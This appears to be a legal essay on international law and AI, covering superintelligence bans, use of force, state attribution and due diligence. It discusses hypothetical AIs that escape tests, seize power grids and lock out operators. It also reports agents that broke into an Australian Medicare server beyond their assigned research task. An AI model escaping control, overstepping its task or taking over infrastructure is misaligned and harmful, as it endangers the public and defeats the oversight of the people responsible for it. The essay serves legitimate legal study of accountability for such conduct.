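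Carayannis and Draper give a better explanation of why states would join a treaty than of why they would comply when they could cheat in secret. The Soviet Union helped to create the Biological Weapons Convention, then violated it by running a huge hidden germ weapons programme. That convention has no inspectorate, and a cyber weapon would be easier to hide than a germ factory. Carayannis and Draper also hope that a superintelligence might respect a peace treaty, but a government could hardly rely on that.

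### A ban on superintelligence itself

A stricter proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would forbid states to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means" and oblige them to stop anyone else from doing so on their territory. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The ban is again defined by its outcome, but the draft adds measurable limits and would presume that unauthorised development beyond them is aimed at superintelligence.

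States would have to ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from a new international agency, and smaller ones would need no approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the agency monitors. Sixteen H100s running constantly at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small group could train something on unmonitored chips but would take a long time to reach the banned level.

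The draft also restricts research that improves the methods for creating frontier models. Recursive self-improvement consists largely of such research, so the agency could ban it even when it needed little computing power. Case A's government and Case B's company would probably have to stop, whatever they wanted the AI for. The group in Case C would not be a party to the treaty, but its government would have to outlaw its work. Turchin and Denkenberger's claim that building such an AI is illegal under national law would then be true in every country that complied. The drafters also suggest that states might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at humanity's expense.

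Cheating would be harder than under Carayannis and Draper's convention, because the agency could keep inspectors at declared sites and demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. The main objection is that the countries with the most advanced AI might refuse to join, because they would have to give up their lead in a very valuable industry. *Global, selective, or both?*, a paper on international cooperation over AI, argues that only global agreements can prevent an arms race in AI weapons, since if one country develops them, others have a reason to follow. The argument is even stronger for superintelligence if, as the drafters believe, a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

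A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The drafters, who say they are not well versed in international law, recognise this problem. They note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Their draft would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out and, as a last resort, allow parties to attack dangerous projects in those countries. But if the United States or China refused to join, its engineers could still lawfully build what the other countries had banned, under the 1986 rule on armaments.

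## When taking over infrastructure is a use of force or an armed attack

A government may lawfully build an AI to seize a rival's power grid, but using it may well be unlawful. Lawyers applying the UN Charter ask whether the seizure is a use of force and, if so, whether it is grave enough to be an armed attack. They don't ask whether it is an "act of war", the term Turchin and Denkenberger use for cyberterrorism.

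### Why "act of war" is no longer the test

Neither of the two articles that Turchin and Denkenberger cite is good evidence that the law already treated cyberterrorism as an act of war when they were written. Scott Shackelford wrote *From Nuclear War to Net War* (2009) after a wave of cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007. He thought it unclear what a victim could lawfully do in response, and he wanted governments to negotiate a treaty on cyberattacks. Until they did, he proposed extending existing treaties to cover cyberattacks, with one set of rules for operations that amount to an armed attack and another for the rest. The title of Cohen's 2010 article, *Cyberterrorism: Are We Legally Ready?*, also suggests that the law was unsettled.

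In the nineteenth century, states could generally go to war when they chose, and a declaration of war changed their legal relations with the enemy and with neutral countries. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 condemned "recourse to war", but governments could still fight and deny that they were at war, as Japan did in Manchuria in 1931. The UN Charter instead bans "force", which covers fighting that neither side calls a war. This ban is wider than the pact's, as Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*.

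The phrase "act of war" still appears in political speeches and some contracts. After the NotPetya malware wiped its computers in 2017, the drug company Merck sued its insurers, who argued that their policies excluded warlike acts. Merck won in a New Jersey appeals court in 2023, but the court was interpreting an insurance policy, not the UN Charter.

"Cyberterrorism" is no better a test, because it mainly describes a motive. An extremist who blacks out a city for political reasons may be a terrorist even though no state has used force, while a government that does the same to win a border dispute may have carried out an armed attack.

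### The two thresholds

The International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force in its *Nicaragua* judgment. The United States had claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose rebels were getting weapons from Nicaragua. The Court held that sending armed bands into another country is an armed attack if its "scale and effects" would have made it more than a frontier incident had regular troops done it. The Court rejected the American claim of self-defence, holding that supplying weapons to rebels was not an armed attack, though it could be a lesser use of force.

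A state that suffers a lesser use of force can still demand an end to it and claim compensation. The United States rejects the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack, and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. The threshold for an armed attack may also be lower than the term suggests. In a 2003 judgment in a case between Iran and the United States, the Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough.

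Lawyers disagree about the lower threshold too. Some think Article 2(4) covers all force between states, however slight. Buchan thinks this reading trivialises the rule and that the harm must be fairly serious, judged by factors such as how long the attack lasts, what it hits and how much damage it does.

According to *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), no state has denied that Article 2(4) applies to cyber operations, and every state that has addressed the question judges such operations by their consequences.

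States have found it harder to agree about self-defence. A UN expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017, according to Martynova (2024) in *«Путешествие в послезавтра»* ("Journey Beyond Tomorrow"). Western governments wanted the report to say explicitly that states could respond to cyberattacks in self-defence, but Russia, China and Cuba resisted. Cuba objected to equating malicious use of computers with an armed attack, and some feared a constant cycle of conflict online. The next group produced a report in 2021, but it left open when a cyber operation is an armed attack.

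Martynova's article in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* is a useful check on a mostly Western literature. She relies on the same judgments as Western lawyers and treats the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* as a leading source. At least in her account, the main disagreement is between governments with different interests, not between Russian and Western readings of the law.

The manual uses the Court's phrase, "scale and effects", for both thresholds. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that counts as one. Rule 71 applies the same comparison to armed attacks. The experts thought an operation would be an armed attack if it killed or seriously injured several people, or caused significant damage to property.

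For harder cases under Rule 69, they listed eight factors that they expected governments to weigh:

- how severe the harm is
- how soon it follows
- how directly the operation causes it
- how far the operation intrudes into the other state's systems
- how easily anyone can measure the effects
- whether the operation has a military character
- how closely a state is involved
- whether international law generally allows acts of that kind, as it does propaganda

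Severity is the most important factor on the list. The list is meant to predict how governments will react, but it assigns no weights, so two governments could apply it honestly to the same blackout and disagree. Martynova doubts that an autonomous system could weigh some of these factors by itself. She thinks it would need limits that people had programmed beforehand, or an operator in control.

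### Stuxnet and the blackout in Ukraine

Stuxnet is the easier of the two best-known cases to classify because it did physical damage, destroying an estimated 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by making them spin at the wrong speeds. The experts behind the first *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013, agreed that it was a use of force, but only some thought it was also an armed attack. Martynova cautiously classes Stuxnet as an early AI-powered operation because it chose its actions according to the machines it found. That seems a stretch, since its programmers had written the rules for those choices in advance.

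Governments have said little about whether Stuxnet was a use of force or an armed attack. None has officially admitted responsibility, though many reports blame the United States and Israel. Iran acknowledged limited damage in 2010 but does not seem to have formally claimed that it had suffered an armed attack. It may have wanted to hide how vulnerable it was, and other governments may have wanted to keep the option of doing something similar. States shape the law partly by what they say about such incidents, so their silence leaves the experts' view with little official support.

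In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The hackers also ruined devices that connected the substations to the control rooms, so engineers had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

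Nobody is known to have died because of the blackout. If only physical damage counts, the case for calling it a use of force rests on a few ruined communication devices. The case is much stronger if loss of function counts, because a grid that delivers no electricity is useless even if every wire is intact. Even then, few lawyers would call a six-hour blackout an armed attack.

A three-week national blackout in midwinter would kill people, because some would freeze and hospitals would run out of generator fuel. Australia says it considers direct and indirect consequences that were reasonably expected, so it would presumably count those deaths.

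### A takeover that breaks nothing

Suppose the AI in Case A gains control of every substation in the rival's grid but leaves the power on. Nothing breaks and nobody notices. The AI could start the three-week blackout at any moment.

Buchan would say that this is not a use of force. He reads state practice as showing that putting software capable of an attack into another country's networks does not count as one, however large the intrusion. In February 2024, for example, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had got into US energy, water and transport networks to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it, and the United States does not seem to have called the intrusion a use of force.

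Buchan adds that such software may be an unlawful *threat* of force. But a secret takeover communicates nothing to the rival, so it may be neither force nor a threat. The rival would then have to rely on weaker rules, such as those on sovereignty and non-intervention, and Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The law on force may therefore barely apply to the takeover until the AI does something with the grid, when it may be too late to prevent the harm.

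Taking over infrastructure with a cyber operation can be compared to soldiers occupying a power station without firing a shot. Buchan thinks that sending troops into another country is not a use of force if they cause no harm or damage, and notes that states do not treat flights by foreign military aircraft through their airspace as force. Other lawyers disagree, citing the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which includes keeping troops in a country after its permission has expired. Buchan replies that the definition was written for a different article of the UN Charter.

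Crimea is a harder example for him because Russian troops seized it in 2014 with very little shooting, and many governments accused Russia of violating the ban on force. If a state can use force by taking territory almost without violence, it might also use force by taking a grid. However, hidden software keeps nobody out of a power station, whereas soldiers inside one keep its engineers out because they are ready to shoot them.

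The rival has a stronger case if the AI locks the engineers out, so that the lights stay on but the owners cannot run the grid or switch the AI off. Buchan accepts that an operation can be a use of force if it impairs how computer networks function or changes their data, provided the harm is serious enough. A control system that no longer responds to its operators has arguably lost its function, even if the power stations still work. The national positions that Buchan and Martynova quote cover damage, lost function and economic harm, but not loss of control on its own.

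Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that only stops something from working is a use of force. Italy said in 2021 that calling such an operation force was controversial. Austria's 2024 position refers to cyber activity that leads to "injury, death or significant physical damage". Ireland went further in 2023 and said that Article 2(4) could apply even if neither the means nor the impact was physical. Buchan places the European Union's 2024 declaration, New Zealand and Costa Rica among those taking a broader view, provided the harm is comparable to that of a conventional attack.

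France would also consider who launched the operation, what it targeted, what effects it had or was intended to have, and how far it intruded. The last factor strengthens the victim's case after a silent takeover, because an AI that controls every substation has intruded about as far as it can. Under the African Union's 2024 position, each case is judged on its facts.

The AI in Case A would also seize the rival's banks. Norway has said that digital sabotage of a country's financial system may be a use of force if it causes widespread economic effects and instability. Denmark, France and the Netherlands take similar positions. Buchan thinks this is too broad because Article 2(4) is about violence. But he accepts that deleting data can be force, so he could still apply the article to an AI that wiped the banks' records, though he would not apply it to one that only caused a stock market crash.

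Lawyers could count the silent takeover as a use of force by looking mainly at its target. Under one approach Martynova describes, any cyberattack on critical national infrastructure is a use of force. She thinks this test alone would go too far, because it would include spying and mere nuisance. Countries also disagree about what is critical. Russian law lists science, mining and metallurgy as well as energy and health care, so Russia could call a minor hack of a steel company a use of force. Estonia's example avoids this problem because it requires serious damage, injury or death as well as a critical target.

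For now, the better view is probably that a secret takeover is not yet a use of force. There is a case that a lockout is one, at least for governments that treat loss of function as sufficient. A long blackout that kills people is a use of force on almost any view.

### Force that nobody intended

Lawyers have rarely had to ask whether force must be intentional, because a government that fires a missile at another country usually does so intentionally. Leys found only two papers that meaningfully discussed how autonomous weapons affect the law on starting a war, as reported in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020). Self-improving AI makes the question of intent more pressing because it might attack a power grid that no official had told it to attack.

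According to Buchan, most scholars think that force must be intentional, but this could mean at least three things. Suppose a government sends an AI to black out a naval base in country B. On the strictest reading, the government violates Article 2(4) only if the AI hits that base. On the second, which most scholars who go into detail prefer, hitting anything in B is enough, but if the AI blacks out country C by mistake, C has not suffered an unlawful use of force. On the third, the government is responsible for C's blackout as well.

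If the government had sent the AI only to copy documents, and the AI cut off the power instead, the government would not be responsible for using force under any of these versions. Buchan thinks this would leave an obvious loophole. He argues that a state violates Article 2(4) if it caused the harm, whatever it intended.

Both sides cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. The pilots had an outdated map, and the bombing killed several Chinese nationals. China called it a gross violation of its sovereignty but did not specifically accuse the United States of violating the ban on force. Some scholars infer that China saw no unlawful use of force because the United States had not meant to hit the embassy.

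Buchan answers that China said its embassy had been "attacked" and that the bombing broke international law "whether deliberate or not". Russia and Iraq also said the bombing violated the UN Charter. But Russia thought the whole NATO campaign violated the Charter, so its remark does not show much about mistakes.

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its air defence system misidentified the plane as a fighter jet. Iran claimed the attack was deliberate, but it also argued before the International Court of Justice that the attack would have been just as unlawful if it had been a mistake. The two governments settled in 1996, so the Court never ruled on this. Buchan concedes Iran's references to gross negligence could support a rule that requires some fault.

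His best evidence, which is more recent, is that none of the national positions on cyberspace he examined makes intention or negligence a condition for a use of force. Australia and New Zealand count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to expected effects. This evidence is fairly thin, because governments that do not mention intention have not necessarily rejected it as a condition. The United States said in 2012 that intent was one factor to consider, but did not make it a requirement.

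International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a similar shift towards effects and foreseeability. The practical reason it gives is that when an opaque system makes the decisions, it may be impossible to find out what anyone intended.

### What a government should have expected

Buchan uses causation to limit his rule, which would otherwise make states responsible for every freak accident. Causation has two parts. The first is that the harm would not have happened "but for" what the state did. This is usually easy to show if a government deploys an AI and the AI cuts off the power.

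The second part is whether the harm is too remote for the state to be responsible for it. Norway looks at how directly the operation led to the harm, and the United States asks whether the operation "proximately" resulted in it. Buchan prefers to ask whether a reasonable state would have expected the harm. For example, a state that locked a hospital's computers for ransom might want only money, but anyone could expect patients to suffer. Under this test, the state would be responsible for the patients' deaths if it should have expected them.

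He applies this test to several accidents. If a government releases AI software without knowing how far it can spread, it is responsible for the damage in other countries. If a technician accidentally lets a Stuxnet-like program out of a nuclear plant, the government that put it there is still responsible, even if it took reasonable steps to contain it, because such programs can be expected to escape. But if freak weather brings down a surveillance drone when the forecast was good, the government has not violated Article 2(4).

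Buchan's last example is the closest to self-improvement. A government programs an AI to copy data from another country's networks, and the AI learns to delete data or shut networks down because this serves its perceived goals. As far as he knew, AI could not yet do this. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly resembled his example. OpenAI's models attacked a company that nobody had chosen as a target, but OpenAI had set them to hack, so they did not acquire the ability against its wishes.

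Buchan thinks governments should not deploy an AI unless they are reasonably confident about what it will do. If they deploy it anyway, he would hold them responsible for any force that results, because a reasonable state would have foreseen the *potential* for it. This is a lower standard than the one he started with, under which a reasonable state must have foreseen that the harm would happen in the ordinary course of events. Almost anything is a potential result of deploying an AI that can rewrite itself, so the lower standard would make a government responsible for nearly everything such an AI did. That is close to the strict liability Buchan says he wants to avoid.

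He also says that his test differs from negligence, since a state can be responsible even if it took every reasonable precaution. That is true of the escaped program in the nuclear plant. But in several of his other examples, responsibility depends on whether the state trained and tested its AI properly, which is much like asking whether it was negligent. A careful government might therefore escape responsibility, and its victim would have to prove what happened inside a secret military laboratory.

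Despite these problems, Buchan's approach seems better suited to AI than requiring intention. If intention were required, a government would face less legal risk the less it understood its own system. It could release an AI into a rival's grid with vague instructions and deny that it had intended a resulting blackout.

### Armed attacks by AI

Katie Johnston argues in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026) that AI, even if fully autonomous, makes little difference to what counts as an armed attack, the higher of the two thresholds. Under the law on resorting to force, how or why someone decided to use force is irrelevant, and the definition of an armed attack does not include fault or intention. It therefore does not matter whether a person or an AI started the attack, or whether either was mistaken. Using AI also does not in itself make an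 attack more or less grave.

An AI might black out fifty cities at once where human hackers could have managed two. This does not undermine her argument, because the attack would be graver due to the number of cities it hit, not the use of AI.

Her claim about intention is more open to dispute. The International Court of Justice mentioned intention in the 2003 case between Iran and the United States, when it noted that nobody had shown that Iran laid a particular mine with the specific intention of harming the ship that hit it. The United States had relied on that incident as part of its claim of self-defence. Most of the Tallinn experts, however, agreed with Johnston. They thought a spying operation that unexpectedly causes serious damage could be an armed attack, because only scale and effects matter.

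Johnston's argument also depends on Buchan's view, or a similar one, that a use of force under Article 2(4) does not require intention. Schmitt and Pakkam point out that every armed attack is legally a use of force. If a use of force must be intended, as some scholars hold, then an unintended attack cannot be an armed attack, however many people it kills.

Suppose the engineers in Case A connect their unfinished AI to the internet for a test. No official has ordered an attack, but the AI shuts down the rival's grid for two weeks and hundreds of people die. Under the version of intention that most scholars prefer, the government may not have used force at all, because it did not mean to attack the rival that day. This is an odd result, since the government was building the AI to attack the rival.

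Buchan would probably hold the government responsible, since anyone who connects a system designed to take over power grids to the internet should expect it to try. If so, the rival has suffered a use of force. On Johnston's view, two weeks without power and hundreds of deaths would very likely make this an armed attack, even if the government immediately apologised and switched the AI off. The apology might still affect whether the rival needed to use force to defend itself.

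If the AI had only taken control of the grid and left the power on, it would matter much less that nobody had ordered the takeover. On Buchan's view, the takeover would not be a use of force, and a government that did not know what its AI had done could hardly be making a threat.

In Case B, a company's model might cause the same two-week blackout after escaping from a test. The effects would be just as grave, but Article 2(4) binds states, so the rival would first have to show that a government was legally responsible for what the company's AI did.

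## Which state answers for a private developer's AI

A state is not normally responsible for what its companies do, so it matters a great deal in law who owns an AI project. Turchin and Denkenberger seem to give ownership little weight when they write that a rival might attack a project even if it is private.

If a company's AI blacks out a foreign power grid and the victim cannot attribute the blackout to the company's home state, that state may still have breached its duty of due diligence. It would then be responsible only for failing to stop the company, not for the blackout itself.

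### When private conduct becomes the state's

Courts treat the main rules on attribution in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles as customary law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 4, a state answers for its organs, such as its ministries, army and courts. In a 2007 judgment about genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice accepted that a group with no official status could count as an organ if it depended completely on the state, but said this would be exceptional. An AI company with its own investors and customers would be far from completely dependent on the state.

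Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but are empowered by law to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that guards a prison. The state answers for how the firm's guards treat prisoners, but not for what the firm does in its other business.

Under Article 8, a state answers for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The Court read "control" strictly in the *Nicaragua* case. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels and helped choose their targets. The Court still did not hold it responsible for the rebels' crimes, because nobody had shown that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test, "overall control", to organised armed groups. In 2007 the Court rejected that test for deciding when a state is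 responsible for a group's conduct.

Under Article 11, a state also answers for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The Court did not treat the seizure itself as Iran's act, even though officials had congratulated the militants. But the continuing occupation and detention of the hostages became Iran's acts once Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah.

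### Bringing the government closer to the company

Suppose the general-purpose model in Case B escapes from a test and blacks out a neighbouring country's grid. On those facts alone, the blackout is not attributable to the company's home state, even though that state registered the company, taxes it and sets its safety rules.

If the defence ministry had signed a contract to use the model, it would be a customer, and the escape would still be the company's act. That could change if a law gave the company part of the state's own work, such as defending government networks, with the power to disable machines abroad. If the model blacked out the grid while doing that work, Article 5 would arguably apply. Under Article 7, the state could not then argue in its defence that the company had exceeded its authority.

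The acts of officials placed inside the company count as the state's own, so the state would answer if a government tester disconnected the safeguards. Neither the officials' presence nor state ownership of the company's shares makes the engineers' acts the state's.

A government can also have great power over a company without controlling what the company's AI does. Csernatoni and Pawlak, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describe an American export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. In practice this disabled the models for every customer. A government's power to switch off a model does not give it effective control of a break-in the model carries out. That power matters more for due diligence, because it shows what the government could do if it learned of a break-in.

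The question is harder if the engineers want to stop training because the model keeps escaping, and the government orders them to continue because a rival is catching up. An order to attack the neighbour's grid would clearly fall under Article 8. But this order is only to train, and the Commission's commentary says that a state giving lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully.

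The neighbour might do better to rely on the order itself, which is an official act and therefore already attributable to the state. Under Buchan's test, described earlier, the state would be responsible for the blackout if a reasonable state would have expected the order to cause it. The engineers' warnings would be good evidence that the state should have expected this. Nobody seems to have tried this argument in court, and a government could answer that it expected the company to contain the model.

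If an intelligence agency's officers use the model to black out the grid, their state is responsible, whoever built the model, because the agency is an organ of the state and the model is its tool. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* describes a November 2025 report by Anthropic that an allegedly Chinese state-sponsored group had misused its Claude Code tool to attack technology companies, banks and government agencies. If the group was part of the Chinese state, or acted on its instructions, China is responsible for the operation. "Sponsorship" alone might not be enough under *Nicaragua*. The United States does not become responsible just because the model was American, and an agency's use of one copy does not make its state responsible for the millions of other people using the same model.

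Finally, the government might exploit an escape it had nothing to do with. If the president announced that the company would keep the grid down until the neighbour gave up a disputed province, this would closely resemble the embassy case. If he only said that the neighbour deserved the blackout, it would probably remain the company's act.

### Due diligence

The leading judgment on due diligence is the International Court of Justice's 1949 ruling in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court held that Albania must have known about them, because it watched the channel closely and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying them. It also held that Albania had a duty to warn the ships and had done nothing. The Court based this duty partly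 on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

The Court did not assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but it let the victim rely on indirect evidence because a victim cannot easily investigate inside another country. Such evidence would matter just as much to a government trying to find out what an official knew about a test in a foreign data centre.

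Rule 6 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the duty of due diligence to cyber operations that affect another state's rights and have "serious adverse consequences" for it. Under Rule 7, a state bound by this duty must take all feasible measures to end such operations. The consequences need not be physical, but inconvenience or a small expense is not enough. According to the manual, a state could breach the duty if it should have known about an operation, even if it did not.

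Suppose Case B's model enters the neighbour's grid on Monday, the company tells its own government on Wednesday, and a blackout follows on Friday. The government has to act from Wednesday. It could order the company to shut the model down, seize the servers if the company refused, and warn the neighbour. If it did all this and the blackout happened anyway, it would have met its duty, because due diligence does not guarantee a result. If it let the test run until Friday to see what the model could do, it would have breached the duty.

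The government's duty before Monday is much less clear. Most of the Tallinn experts rejected a general duty to prevent harmful cyber operations or to monitor networks for them. They accepted that a duty to act could begin before an operation started, but only if someone was already taking steps towards a particular one. On this view, a government that knows its AI companies often lose control of their models still has no duty to regulate them until it knows, or should know, about a specific attack.

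Environmental law is stricter. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged crops and trees in Washington state, and it ordered controls on the smelter to prevent more damage. Later cases require states to take precautions against a significant risk of harm across a border. An AI company, like a smelter, does something lawful that can cause harm in other countries. If the same rule applied to AI, a government would have to set safety conditions before a dangerous test, as it would for a chemical plant. But states have not generally accepted such a rule for software, and *Trail Smelter* is a weaker precedent because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for the damage.

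The narrower duty is already disputed. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to support a general legal duty of due diligence. Britain and Israel have also denied that practice supports a binding rule for cyberspace, and New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced that one exists. These governments can point to one of the UN's eleven voluntary norms, under which states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts in cyberspace. They argue that states would not have called the duty voluntary if it were already binding.

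France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and many others accept that the duty is binding. Their best argument is that *Corfu Channel* stated a general rule about territory, which already covers servers located there, so cyberspace needs no separate rule. The voluntary norm may therefore repeat part of an existing duty. Reading the judgment as a general rule seems better, but a victim would find it hard to enforce the duty against a state that rejects it.

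Even governments that accept the duty have not thought much about AI that acts by itself. Liivoja and Väljataga note that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* mentions programs that can operate autonomously but does not examine what this means for the law.

The group in Case C has announced its plan, so its government can hardly claim ignorance. That government would have to stop the group once it knew of preparations for an attack that could seriously harm other states. In Case B, the government may know only what the company chooses to tell it.

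### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a server belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, puts the breach between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia.

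The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's code and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted data or kept its access.

Business Standard's *When AI agents go rogue* says the agents' task was to look for weaknesses in systems, whereas OpenAI and the Australian government describe it as a search for statistics. OpenAI also describes how the agent ran commands on the server. That makes it hard to maintain the doubt, mentioned in *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, about whether the agent hacked anything or only read published information.

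Stone (2026) calculates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's security staff noticed the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

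Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and said the agents' dealings with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

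OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said that OpenAI had waited to tell those affected because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned that it was better to tell them early with partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and had reported another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

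On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review but did not release the full report. It plans an AI safety regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Albanese spoke of mandatory reporting, but the recommendation is only to "consider" it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government expects to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Until then companies decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create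 regulator after OpenAI breach*.

OpenAI does not seem to face prosecution. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Marles said in September the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. The federal police later told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest partly compiled by AI. The digest also states that the agent broke no current law, but gives no legal reasoning. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked him about this.

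### Whether the United States broke international law

This discussion has mostly been about Australian law. International lawyers do not seem to have published an analysis of the break-in, so the answers have to be inferred from the general rules.

The United States is almost certainly not responsible for what the agent did. Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered the intrusion. OpenAI is not an American state organ, and nothing public suggests that it was exercising governmental authority when it tested how well an agent could look up Australian health spending. Washington has not adopted OpenAI's conduct either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Hugging Face break-in that creators are liable for what they build, which is close to the opposite. OpenAI's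 agents had also dealt improperly with American government sites, including the Census Bureau's.

Under the prevailing legal view, only states can violate another state's sovereignty, so the agent did not breach Australia's sovereignty unless its conduct is attributable to the United States. Alpert's statement that American technology breached an ally's "sovereign network" is fair politically, but may not be correct in law.

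Even if American spies had sent the agent, lawyers would disagree about whether it violated Australia's sovereignty. The Tallinn experts agreed that a state violates sovereignty if its cyber operation causes physical damage on another state's territory or interferes with functions only a government performs, such as holding elections. Most of them also counted a loss of function that requires repair. They could not agree about milder effects, and this agent read some files and created a tiny one. Australia took the portal offline three months later, but to fix a flaw that was there before the agent.

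France and the African Union take a stricter view, under which a state's unauthorised entry into a government network can itself violate sovereignty. Britain would see no violation because it denies that there is a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a position. Governments also routinely spy on one another without calling it a violation of sovereignty. The case against the United States would therefore be weak even if the break-in were attributed to it.

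Due diligence gives Australia little more, even if the duty is binding and OpenAI ran the agent on American soil. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until August, and no public evidence shows that American officials knew before Australian ones did. The agent's access appears to have ended by then, so there was nothing left to stop. The harm was also probably too small for Rule 6. Australia's own stated position on international law is that a state should take reasonable steps if it is aware of an "internationally wrongful act" coming from its territory and can end it. A private company's break-in would not usually be such an act.

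The 30 days of silence in August and September are the most troubling part, but the duty to warn in *Corfu Channel* fell on a government that knew about the mines. International law did not oblige OpenAI to warn Australia. If American law had required OpenAI to tell the federal government within a day, the United States would have known by mid-August. Its silence would then have been much harder to justify if the flaw had threatened hospitals rather than statistics.

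That gives governments some incentive not to ask their companies too much. The main legal answer is constructive knowledge, meaning what a state should have known, and this is becoming easier to show. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says of lawsuits against companies that proving someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The same seems true of governments. But under the Tallinn experts' narrower view, general knowledge that American agents break into systems would still not be enough without signs of a particular attack.

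### The responsibility gap

An AI that chooses its own targets might seem to leave nobody responsible. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper on automated network defence, makes a similar objection, that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence depend on "identifiable human intent". In his Lowy Institute article, Alpert warns of a hostile act that nobody decided to commit.

The objection is too broad, because the 2001 articles do not generally require intent. Intent matters only if the rule that the state broke requires it. Due diligence depends on what a state knew or should have known. Attribution under Article 8 requires that someone gave instructions or exercised control, but a state can instruct people to run a system without intending everything the system does.

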